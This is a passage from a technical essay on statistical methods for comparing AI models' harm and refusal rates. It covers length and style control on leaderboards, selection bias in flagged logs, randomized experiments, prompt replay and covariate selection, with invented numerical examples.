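In another invented example, the company again assigns prompts at random. Of every 1,000 prompts, 500 are mild, 300 moderate and 200 severe. For both models, the probability that an answer is harmful is 1% on mild prompts, 10% on moderate ones and 40% on severe ones. O answers every prompt. N refuses 60% of mild prompts and answers all the others.

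| Prompts | Answered by O | Harmful answers from O | Answered by N | Harmful answers from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 500 | 5 | 200 | 2 |
| Moderate (300) | 300 | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Severe (200) | 200 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| All (1,000) | 1,000 | 115 | 700 | 112 |

Over all prompts, the harm rate is 11.5% for O and 11.2% for N. These rates measure the target quantity, which is how often each model would produce a harmful answer if both received the same prompts. Among answered prompts, the rate is 11.5% for O and 16.0% for N. These rates measure how often a reader of each model's answers will find a harmful one, which helps a company decide how many reviewers to hire.

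N's rate of harmful answers, 16.0%, is higher than O's because N's refusals removed mild prompts from the denominator and left the severe ones. If O had received only the prompts that N answered, 16.0% of its answers would have been harmful too, so the higher rate doesn't mean that N handles any prompt worse than O does.

An analyst who has recorded severity can compare answered prompts within each severity level, and will correctly find that the two models' answers are equally harmful. But this comparison still ignores refusals. Suppose N instead refuses 90% of severe prompts and no others. Sending prompts to N would then cut the harm rate from 11.5% to 4.3%, but the comparison within levels would again find no difference, because N reduces harm only by refusing.

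The harm rate over all prompts counts every refusal as harmless. In the original example, N refuses 300 prompts to prevent three harmful answers, and most people would think that a poor trade. A harm rate over all prompts is therefore much more informative when reported with the refusal rate.

### Length control in AlpacaEval

Some leaderboards deliberately adjust for answer length. The 2024 version of AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, gave 805 instructions to a model and to a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also served as the judge, estimating the probability that the model's answer to each instruction was better than the baseline's. The model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

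The judge favoured long answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They responded by fitting a regression:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

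The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and tanh limits the influence of very large differences in length. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

The result is meant to show what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, a variable through which part of the model's effect passes. They want to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains when length is held at a chosen value. This corresponds to τ in the equations above, so they intend to remove ab.

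Avoiding the unintended bias from U requires assuming that nothing affects both the length of an answer and the judge's preference, apart from what the model and instruction terms capture. The regression also has to describe the effect of length correctly, including at lengths that a model rarely produces.

Their own test compares a model's adjusted win rates when it is instructed to give more or less detail. If length control were perfect and the instructions changed only length, those rates would be the same. For Mixtral, the rate stays between 23.0% and 23.7%. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it rises from 21.6% with concise answers to 33.8% with detailed ones. Asking for more detail presumably also changes what an answer contains, so we can't tell from this test how much of that rise is a failure of the method.

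Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Human voters like long answers too, and Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for this. The improvement is therefore some evidence that the automated judge favored long answers more than people did, but it isn't evidence that length should be ignored.

### Answers of a length the model never gives

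A more basic objection is that some models never give answers of the comparison length, so no data can show how the judge would rate one, and the estimate comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 units of length on AlpacaEval, against 2,049 for the baseline. Length control nearly doubled its win rate, from 15.8% to 30.2%, and moved it up 20 places. The adjustment may be fair, but it depends on extrapolation for any instruction where the model was always brief.

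Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, report a more extreme case. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base, and people compared the results. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gave a median answer of 61 tokens, roughly 45 words. Even with length and formatting controlled, its rating was 207 points below a reference model's. After another round of training, its median answer was 508 tokens and the gap was 35 points. We can't tell from the two ratings whether the extra training improved the content or the first adjustment underestimated how much people dislike very short answers.

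The objection is especially relevant to safety comparisons because refusals are usually short. A regression can attribute some of a model's losses from refusing to the length of its answers, which partly removes those losses from the adjusted score. It is also hard to say what a refusal as long as a full answer would be.

Dubois and colleagues guard against a deliberate version of this problem. A developer could cut off every answer that was likely to lose anyway. Poor answers would then always be short, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and the adjusted win rate would rise. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model first.

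### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which the chance that A beats B depends on the difference in their strengths. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the differences in style:

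P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style differences).

The four style features are the answer's length in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold passages in it. For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which uses the same method, describes the question as what people would prefer if all the answers had the same style. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

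Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. A model that explains its reasoning writes more and may also get more answers right. They also mention that an analyst could add words associated with refusal to the style features. Adjusting for those words would estimate how people would vote if both models refused equally often, which is a strange way to compare models that differ mainly in what they refuse.

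According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to unadjusted ratings in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. They correct for the advantages of appearing on the left and of coming from the developer whose model wrote the earlier turns. Both are set before the two models answer, so adjusting for them removes no part of the models' effect. Arena has also developed a control for sentiment, but cautions that positive answers may be better ones.

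Controlling for style can change the conclusion. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, it reduced the reference model's lead over the best agent-trained model from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to one (1,095 to 1,094). On Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, switching on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether adjustment makes Compar:IA's ranking a better measure of capability. It compared rankings based on 127,092 votes on 116 models with benchmarks that don't depend on human preference. For the 38 models also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, the raw ranking's rank correlation with the index was 0.717. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after also adjusting for length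 and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although every interval for the difference included zero.

These results don't support the idea that the adjusted score isolates the model's real ability from the presentation of its answers, though they also don't show that adjustment makes the ranking worse. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. The raw ranking at least has a clear meaning, since it describes which answers people preferred.

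The coefficients for individual features are less reliable than the overall adjustment. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard to separate each feature's association with winning. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more bold text goes with 20.4% higher odds of winning when they adjust only for formatting, but 11.0% when they also adjust for length and language. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for bold text was 0.223 in the first round of voting and −0.007 in the second.

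### Later turns of a conversation

A user's second message depends on the model's first answer, so adjusting for anything in later turns means adjusting for something the model influenced. Fresh and Shin (2026) illustrate this in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* with an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist assigned to the uncivil chatbot calms the exchange, while an internet troll escalates it with an insult. Although the chatbot is assigned at random, how uncivil each conversation becomes also depends on the user, so comparing civil with uncivil conversations would partly compare therapists with trolls.

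The same thing happens if an analyst compares harm rates at the second answer. Suppose 1,000 people, again assigned at random, start a conversation with each model, and 200 of each group are determined to get harmful material. With O, half of all users send a second message. N refuses more, so half of the determined users persist but only a quarter of the others do. The second answer is harmful for 30% of the determined users and 2% of the others, whichever model gives it. Among conversations that reach a second answer, the harm rate is 7.6% for O (38 of 500) and 11.3% for N (34 of 300), although N gave fewer harmful second answers. Dividing by the 1,000 people who started with each model gives a fair comparison, 3.8% for O and 3.4% for N.

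Fresh and Shin show that adjusting for the conversation so far requires sequential ignorability, which means that once the history is fixed, nothing else affects both the model's next message and the outcome. They doubt that this holds in practice, because a transcript may not capture a person's changing beliefs or engagement. The condition seems more plausible for a chatbot than they suggest, provided the log contains everything the model received, because beliefs and engagement can affect the model's messages only through that input.

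Their other objection is harder to overcome. Nearly every conversation history is unique, so few conversations have the same history but different continuations. Comparing two models is even harder, because from the second turn onwards each history contains text that one of the models wrote.

Fresh and Shin also warn that messages combine many features. A more civil message may also sound more expert or less emotional, so even randomly assigning messages doesn't isolate the effect of civility. The same problem affects any attempt to separate the effect of length from the effect of what the extra words say.

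Arena recently changed two of its scores for AI agents, which had counted only what happened after a mistake. Steerability measured whether a model fixed its mistake right after a user corrected it, and Bash Recovery measured how quickly it recovered from a failed command. Neither gave a model credit for avoiding mistakes. In September and October 2026, Arena redefined them to cover every turn it could judge and every command. (It announced further changes to its agent methodology in November.)

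The old kind of score could also be lower for a better model because the mistakes it still made were harder to fix. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and both models fix 90% of their mistakes on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. O makes a mistake on 40% of both kinds, and N on 5% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. O fixes 65% of its mistakes and N only 50%, because most of N's mistakes are on hard tasks. But O leaves 14% of all tasks with an unfixed mistake, compared with about 6% for N.

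### Logs that keep only flagged conversations

Safety teams often keep only conversations that a classifier flagged or a user reported. Pearl analyses this kind of selection with a variable S, entry into the data, which both the treatment and the outcome affect. Let β₁ be the effect of T on S and β₂ the effect of Y on S. If T has no effect on Y and there is no confounding, holding S fixed in a linear model gives

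bias = −β₁β₂ / (1 − β₁²).

When both effects are 0.4, the bias is −0.19. This bias involves only two links, so it is about seven times as large as M-bias with links of the same strength.

The next example shows where the negative sign comes from. Both models give harmful answers in 10% of conversations, and the monitor flags 80% of those conversations. It also flags 20% of N's harmless conversations but 5% of O's, because the company watches its new model more closely.

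| Conversations | O | N |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless and flagged | 450 | 1,800 |
| Harmful share of flagged | 64% | 31% |

In the flagged data, N looks half as harmful as O because close monitoring filled N's part of the log with false alarms. If the company also reports how many conversations each model had, the analyst can divide 800 by 10,000 for both and correctly find no difference. This works as long as the monitor catches the same share of harmful conversations from each model. User reports may not meet that condition if one model's users are more likely to complain.

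Selection causes less bias if flagging depends only on harm and not on the model. Then β₁ is zero, and there is no bias when the models are equally harmful. When they aren't, selection still distorts the difference in harm rates. Suppose N's answers are harmful in 20% of conversations and O's in 10%, and the monitor flags 80% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones from either model. Among flagged conversations, 80% of N's and 64% of O's are harmful, a difference of 16 points instead of 10. The odds ratio is 2.25 in both the full log and the flagged conversations, so it is the better measure here.

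Adjusting for an instrument affects selection bias and confounding bias differently. Pearl shows that it leaves pure selection bias unchanged, in both linear and non-linear models, because the instrument carries no further information about Y once T and S are fixed. In the linear example, the bias would stay at −0.19 if the analyst adjusted for a randomly assigned default model. An estimate that passes Pearl's test for unmeasured confounding may therefore still have severe selection bias.

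The result holds only if selection doesn't depend on causes of the treatment. If the monitor also flags accounts based on the user's occupation, and occupation influences which model people choose, selection can create confounding as well. Adjusting for the default would then amplify that part of the bias.

### When a post-treatment variable helps

When the users in a log chose their own models, a variable recorded after the answer may still be the best available proxy for an unmeasured confounder. Suppose the only measure of a user's intent is a risk score from a classifier run on the whole conversation, including the model's answer. The score is post-treatment, but it may mostly reflect what the user asked for.

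If risky intent U affects both the choice of N and harm by 0.5, and the models are equally harmful, the raw comparison has a bias of 0.25 in the usual linear model. If U affects the score by 0.8 and the model affects the score by 0.1, adjusting for the score reduces the bias to 0.05. If those effects are instead 0.6 and 0.5, the adjusted bias is −0.25, as large as the raw bias but in the opposite direction.

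Whether to adjust for the score therefore depends on how much confounding there was and how strongly the model affects the score. With random assignment there is no confounding to remove, and adjusting for even the better of these two scores would create a bias of −0.04. If the log still contains the prompts, the analyst can avoid the problem by running the classifier on the prompt alone.

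## Experiments and replay: comparisons that need no covariates to be valid

Analysts adjust for covariates to try to correct for the nonrandom assignment of models to prompts. They can sometimes avoid the problem by assigning models at random or by sending the same stored prompts to both models.

### Assigning the model at random

Assigning T by coin flip removes every arrow into T, so the raw difference in refusal rates estimates the target. In the linear formulas, the unmeasured causes then have no effect on treatment, so M-bias and amplified bias are both zero whatever the other coefficients are. Adjusting for a pre-treatment collider or instrument therefore causes no bias, but adjusting for a variable the model can change still does.

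Adjusting for pre-treatment covariates can still make the estimate more precise, because one model may receive a few more sensitive prompts by chance. With the refusal rates from the first invented log and a quarter of prompts sensitive, comparing the models within each kind of prompt reduces the sampling variance by about 13%, as much as collecting 15% more prompts would.

The company can randomize prompts or accounts. Randomizing each prompt gives more units, but O's answer to one message can affect what the user then asks N. Randomizing accounts avoids this but makes the estimate less precise, because prompts from one account resemble each other. If users can switch away from their assigned model, the analyst should compare accounts by the model assigned, not the model used, since the choice to switch isn't random.

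Detecting rare harms takes very large experiments. If O gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 10,000 and N gives one to 2 in 10,000, an experiment needs about 235,000 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Experiments also give people a model they didn't choose, so Jin and Syrgkanis expect them to stay small.

### Replaying the same prompts

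In a replay, each prompt serves as its own comparison. This invented example sends 2,000 stored prompts to both models.

| | O refuses | O answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| N refuses | 85 | 30 | 115 |
| N answers | 70 | 1,815 | 1,885 |
| All | 155 | 1,845 | 2,000 |

N refuses 5.75% of the prompts and O refuses 7.75%. The 1,900 prompts on which the models agree cancel out, so the difference depends only on the discordant pairs, where one model refuses and the other answers:

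difference = (30 − 70) / 2,000 = −2.0 points

standard error = √[30 + 70 − (30 − 70)² / 2,000] / 2,000 = 0.50 points.

The 95% interval runs from −3.0 to −1.0 points. If each model instead received a separate random sample of 2,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.79 points, and matching the replay's precision would take about 2.5 times as many prompts.

Both models receive identical prompts, so there is nothing to adjust for. The same model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. This randomness adds discordant pairs in both directions, which widens the interval without shifting the estimate. Running each prompt several times narrows the interval again.

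Replay requires the analyst to reproduce what the model received, including system instructions, files and memory, and to use the same model version and sampling settings. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, describe a check that can be applied here to the model that originally answered. Among the prompts that O refuses in 30% of replays, O should have refused about 30% in the log. If it refused 50%, the replay is missing something. They note that providers have kept most older models available but have withdrawn some, while anyone running an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely.

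### When the outcome depends on the user

An analyst can tell from the text of a replayed answer whether it is a refusal. Replay can't supply a user's rating, though, because the user never saw the new answer. Jin and Syrgkanis handle outcomes like ratings by combining replay with a small experiment.

Their diagram has five variables: the context C (the prompt and anything else the model receives), the user's hidden state U, the model T, the answer A and a score Y between 0 and 1. U affects both which model people choose and how they score its answer. Once C and T are fixed, U has no effect on A. T affects Y only through A, which rules out brand effects, so an experiment should probably hide the model's name in case people rate an answer higher because it comes from the newer model.

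There are three sources of data. A large log records contexts, answers and scores for models that users chose. A small experiment records the same things for models assigned at random. Replay produces any model's answer to any stored context, but no scores. Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay produces the answers the model would really have given, and the experiment could have produced those answers too.
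- The score means the same thing everywhere, so the same user in the same state would score the same answer alike in the log and the experiment.
- The user's hidden state doesn't affect the answer once the context and model are fixed. This limits the method to single-round exchanges.
- The experiment's contexts come from the population that the claim is about.

Their proof then takes four steps:

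1. In the experiment, chance picks the model and U doesn't affect the answer. People who receive answer a in context c therefore have the same mix of hidden states as everyone else in that context, and their average score, r(c, a), is a fair score for the answer.
2. Because the score means the same thing everywhere, r(c, a) would still apply if everyone had to use model t.
3. Replay shows which answers model t gives in context c. Averaging r(c, a) over those answers gives the model's value in that context.
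4. Averaging over contexts gives the model's overall value.

The proof does not rely on the log, which can only reduce estimation error. The log's scores for a given answer come from people who chose the model that wrote it, so comparing scores is still biased even when the answers and contexts are identical.

Jin and Syrgkanis say that identification requires both replay and the experiment, but this seems too strong for overall values. Their theorem covers only models included in the experiment, and each such model's average randomized score is already an unbiased estimate of its value. Replay is mainly useful for applying a scoring rule learned from a few hundred ratings to many more answers. The same reasoning might extend to a new model whose answers resemble ones people have already scored. That would be more valuable, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

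The assumption about the hidden state fails in longer conversations, because users' state affects their later messages, which in turn affect the model's later answers. It also fails under personalization if the model has access to a memory of the user that is missing from the stored context.

### How much the log helps

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of learning the scoring rule. They measured regret, the average gap in score between the best model for each context and the model the method recommends.

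Their summarization test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarization systems. A language model judged each stored summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted those qualities differently. The table gives the regret for five of the methods. Column headings show the number of log records, then the number of randomized scores.

| Method | 2,000 / 20 | 2,000 / 200 | 20,000 / 20 | 20,000 / 200 |
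|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log corrected by experiment | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Text features from log, scores from experiment | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

With 20 randomized scores, pooling did as well as or better than every other method in the table. With 200, the experiment-only method, which ignores the log, did best, but only by 0.0007 and 0.0002, margins too small to trust. With 20 scores, that method's regret was 0.0170 in the runs with the small log and 0.0140 in the runs with the large one. Because the method doesn't use the log, this difference is presumably due to chance, and it is larger than most of the differences between the leading methods. Each of the 30 runs tested the recommendations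 on only about ten articles.

Other comparisons in the paper conflict on when to ignore the log. In a simulation with known true scores and 20,000 log records, the experiment-only method performed best at five of six levels of self-selection with 100 randomized scores, and at none with 20. The pattern reversed in a separate comparison on the real summaries with the same log size, where the method performed best at four levels with 20 scores and at none with 100. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that no method is best everywhere.

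People comparing models usually care more about each model's overall value than about which model is best for each article. With 20,000 log records, the typical error in estimating overall value was 0.0835 for the experiment-only method, 0.0479 for the log-only method, and 0.0201 for the method that takes text features from the log and scores from the experiment. However, this last method had the worst regret. These figures are averages over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 scores.

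The randomized scores can also correct a model value estimated from the log. For each model, the analyst averages the amount by which the scoring rule misses the randomized scores, then adds that average to the model's estimated value. With 800 randomized scores, this correction reduced the error of the log-only estimate from 0.0479 to 0.0310. In a simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately poor scoring rule, it reduced the error from 0.0738 to 0.0347 with 400 randomized scores, and from 0.0663 to 0.0154 with 3,200.

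The coding test used stored software patches that AI agents had written for real bug reports, with 2,000 log records and 100 randomized scores. Each patch's score combined its size, locality and focus with whether it fixed the bug. When fixing the bug had zero weight, the method that takes only features from the log had a regret 0.0039 lower than the better of the log-only and pooled methods. When fixing the bug had full weight, the method's regret was 0.0415 higher than the better of those two. The patch features explained 35% of the variation in the score in the first case and 8% in the second.

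In both tests, Jin and Syrgkanis built the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling the same stored outputs. Their results therefore concern estimation error and can't show whether the five assumptions hold in a real product.

### Showing one of two answers at random

Athey and colleagues propose another design for comparing language models. Both models answer each prompt, the system shows the user one answer at random, and the user rates it. The system also records the features of the answer it didn't show.

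In this invented example, ratings run from 1 to 5. The ratings alone give a fair comparison of the two models. The analyst can also use the unshown answers to estimate how much users mind a refusal.

| Pair of answers | Shown a refusal | Average rating | Shown an answer | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models refuse | 400 | 1.5 | 0 | n/a |
| One model refuses | 300 | 2.0 | 300 | 3.5 |
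| Neither refuses | 0 | n/a | 9,000 | 4.2 |

Comparing everyone who saw a refusal with everyone who saw an answer gives a gap of 2.5 rating points. But prompts that both models refuse differ from prompts that neither refuses, both in who sent them and in what they requested. Chance determined whether the user saw a refusal only in the middle row, where the gap is 1.5. Athey and colleagues therefore keep only the discordant pairs, which are those that differ on the feature.

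They compare this estimate with covariate adjustment in a linear example where an unrecorded trait affects both the content people see and the outcome. The estimate from the randomized pair stays correct however strong that link is, because the trait is the same whichever item the person sees. The adjusted regression becomes more biased as the link grows. Its bias equals the trait's effect on the outcome times the trait's covariance with the part of the feature that the covariates don't explain, divided by the variance of that part. Bias amplification occurs because this same denominator shrinks as the covariates explain more of the feature.

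The unshown answer can't affect the rating, so it also provides a placebo test. If its features still predict the rating after the analyst adjusts for the shown answer's feature and the covariates, either confounding remains or another feature of the shown answer matters.

The estimate applies to refusals as these models write them. If refusals are also shorter or colder than other answers, the 1.5 points include the effect of those differences. Generating two answers roughly doubles the computation, but it gives the company a paired comparison of refusal rates on current traffic, with the full input each model would have received. Athey and colleagues propose this design for comparing models but report no trial of it.

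### How well replay predicts live use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares OpenAI's replay forecasts with what happened after release. The researchers sample recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off at a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next answer. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they apply the same measurements to live traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the tests covered four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations, and that the researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they could see any live data.

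*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among categories whose live rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Guessing would be right about half the time. The result is good evidence that replay can detect large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and the figure excludes smaller changes, which are harder to predict.

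Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, found a large gap between models' answers offline and in users' own accounts. They recruited 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste 13 prompts into their accounts, and sent the same prompts to the same models offline, through a programming interface with no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time offline and 35% of the time in users' accounts. The chat products may also add their own instructions, so personal history may not explain the whole gap. But adding simulated user histories or profiles to the offline prompts also changed the answers.

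None of the 13 prompts tested refusals, and four were benchmark questions that Wang and colleagues chose because the answers already varied. The study therefore doesn't show how much personalization affects refusal rates. If personalization raised both models' refusal rates by the same amount, a replay without user history would still measure the difference between them correctly, but it wouldn't if one model responded more strongly to that history.

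### What replay misses

People adapt their prompts to the model they are using. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) studied users assigned to one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. Running DALL-E 2 users' prompts on both models isolated the effect of the model, while running both groups' prompts on DALL-E 3 isolated the effect of adapting the prompts. This adaptation accounted for a substantial share of the improvement, which a replay of old prompts would have missed.

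When the outcome is refusal, the result can depend on whose prompts the analyst replays. In this invented example, N's users have learned to explain why they are asking.

| Source of prompts | Refused by O | Refused by N |
|---|---|---|
| O's users | 4% | 7% |
| N's users | 3% | 4% |

In replay, N's refusal rate is 3 points higher than O's on O's prompts and 1 point higher on N's prompts. In live use, each model refuses 4% of its own users' prompts. An analyst with both logs should report both replays, because the 3-point gap may be closer to what O's users would experience on their first day with N. An experiment that assigns accounts to O or N for several weeks would also capture how users adapt.

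Prompts that testers collected because one model failed on them are much less fair. Suppose O and N each give harmful answers to 300 of 10,000 prompts, and 100 of those prompts are the same for both. On the 300 prompts that O failed, O fails every time and N fails a third of the time, although the models are equally harmful overall. Using the 300 prompts that N failed would reverse the result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that developers' usual tests include real prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial, and the difficulty of a prompt often depends on the model that first received it. Even a random sample can become dated. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not produce the same failures, or failure rates, as current private traffic.

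Later turns cause a similar problem. If the analyst replays the third message of a conversation with O, N has to continue from two answers that O wrote. N might have refused at the start, or given an answer that led the user to ask something else. OpenAI's researchers call their method a single-turn approximation for this reason, and add that it may not fully reproduce the state of any tools the model was using. Replaying only opening messages avoids making N continue from O's answers, but misses harm that develops over a long conversation.

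Replay also can't show what people do with an answer. It might show that N gives more specific advice about medication than O, but not whether anyone takes a dangerous dose as a result, or whether someone N refuses to help finds worse advice elsewhere. Measuring those outcomes requires randomly assigning people to models and following them after they receive answers, and the experiment may need hundreds of thousands of people if the harm is rare.

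## Choosing what to adjust for

An analyst who cannot randomize models or replay prompts has to rely on covariates. Statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing them, which differ mainly in how much the analyst must know about the causes of the treatment and the outcome.

| Rule | Adjust for | What the analyst must know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretreatment criterion | Everything measured before treatment | The order of events | Colliders and instruments |
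| Common-cause rule | Causes of both treatment and outcome | Two facts about each covariate | The log omits a common cause |
| Back-door criterion | Any set that blocks every back-door path | The whole diagram | The diagram is wrong, or no recorded set works |
| Disjunctive cause criterion | Causes of treatment, outcome or both | Two facts about each covariate | No recorded set works |
| Revised disjunctive criterion | The same, minus known instruments, plus proxies for unmeasured confounders | Also which covariates are instruments or proxies | Near-instruments and misjudged proxies |
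| Ranking by outcome | The strongest causes of the outcome | Rough effects on the outcome | A needed covariate has no effect of its own on the outcome |

The pretreatment criterion requires the least knowledge, but it can still be unclear which variables came before treatment. VanderWeele gives the example of a study of exercise and heart disease that records weight and exercise at the same visit. Weight may affect how much people exercise, but past exercise may also have affected their weight. He recommends using weight from an earlier visit. In a usage log, the analyst can similarly measure an account's history only up to the day N became available, which excludes later refusals that N may have caused.

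Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022) attribute much of the disagreement about these rules in *Confounder Selection* to confusion between the covariates a study records and all the covariates that matter. If a log recorded everything relevant, the pretreatment and common-cause rules would both control for confounding. When the log is incomplete, the common-cause rule can omit a covariate that would have controlled for it. In the earlier example, where the user's job is unrecorded, the rule leaves out the text of her prompt because it isn't a common cause, even though adjusting for it would block the confounding path.

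### The disjunctive cause criterion

VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011), in *A new criterion for confounder selection*, proposed asking two questions about each pre-treatment covariate: does it affect the treatment, and does it affect the outcome? The analyst adjusts for it if the answer to either is yes. They proved that if any set of the recorded covariates is enough to control for confounding, the set chosen this way is enough too. The analyst doesn't need to know how the covariates affect one another. (Guo and colleagues state the result with a technical condition that excludes exact cancellations between effects.)

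This rule means adjusting for the prompt's text but not for whether the company reviewed an account, as long as reviews affect neither the model nor the refusals. It therefore avoids M-bias without requiring a full causal diagram.

The guarantee doesn't apply if no set of recorded covariates is enough, and *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) warns that the rule may then perform less well. Cinelli and colleagues describe a case that the diagram alone can't settle, the M-structure with an extra arrow from M to Y. If that arrow has coefficient f, the unadjusted bias is abf, where a and b are the effects of U₁ on T and M. The adjusted bias is the same as in the exact M-structure.

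M now affects the outcome, so the disjunctive rule includes it. With a, b, c and d all at 0.5, the adjusted bias is −0.067. The unadjusted bias is 0.025 if f is 0.1 and 0.10 if f is 0.4, so following the rule makes the bias larger in the first case and smaller in the second. To decide whether to adjust for M, the analyst has to judge how strongly it affects the outcome.

For studies where some confounding remains, VanderWeele's 2019 revision drops known instruments, because adjusting for them would amplify that confounding, and adds proxies for unmeasured common causes. Suppose risky intent (U) affects both T and Y by 0.5, and affects a recorded covariate by 0.8. That covariate affects neither T nor Y, so the original rule leaves it out and the bias stays at 0.25. Adjusting for it reduces the bias to 0.11. Guo and colleagues note that the original rule can leave more bias than adjusting for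 everything, and this example shows one way that can happen.

VanderWeele warns that a proxy should represent a common cause of treatment and outcome. A variable that is instead affected by one cause of treatment and a separate cause of the outcome is a collider. A user's count of past refusals may be both a proxy and a collider, so the revised rule doesn't determine whether to adjust for it.

He also expects analysts to drop instruments only rarely, because they would have to know that the variable has no other link to the outcome. A company that randomized its own product default knows this, but an outside researcher with the same log usually doesn't.

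### Ranking covariates by outcome

The revised rule keeps near-instruments because they affect the outcome a little. Pearl's advice to rank covariates by their importance for the outcome would discard many of them. He argues that when there are no unmeasured confounders, this does no harm, because adjusting for the direct causes of the outcome gives the same estimate in large samples as adjusting for the direct causes of the treatment. When unmeasured confounders remain, adjusting for causes of the outcome is safer.

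The ranking has to reflect causal effects rather than regression coefficients, because an instrument can have a large coefficient in a regression that includes T. Data from before N's launch can help, because O answered every prompt then. In that data, topic could predict refusals, but a default that the company later assigned at random could not. Checking which covariates predict refusals before the launch screens out instruments but not colliders, which may still predict refusals through a shared cause.

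Ranking by outcome can also discard a covariate the analyst needs. Suppose a customer's industry affects its price tier by 0.8 and refusals by 0.3, and the tier affects use of N by 0.6 but has no direct effect on refusals. If the log doesn't record industry, the raw comparison has a bias of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. Adjusting for the tier removes all of this bias, but the tier would come last in the ranking. The disjunctive rule would include the tier because it affects the treatment.

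If the log records industry and the analyst adjusts for it, the tier is linked to refusals only through the model. The tier is then an instrument, and adjusting for it too would amplify any remaining confounding. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) makes the general point that whether a covariate is an instrument or a predictor of the outcome depends on what the analyst has already included.

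### Adjusting when the structure is unknown

Often an analyst can't tell whether a covariate C is a confounder or an instrument, and has to consider which mistake would leave more bias. The next table uses the linear model from the theory of amplification, with an unmeasured confounder that creates a bias of 0.09. If C is a confounder, it affects the outcome by 0.3 and biases the comparison in the same direction as the unmeasured confounder. Each middle column gives the bias without and with adjustment for C.

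| Correlation of C with treatment | If C is an instrument | If C is a confounder | Adjust unless the chance that C is an instrument exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.12 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 → 0.25 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 33% |

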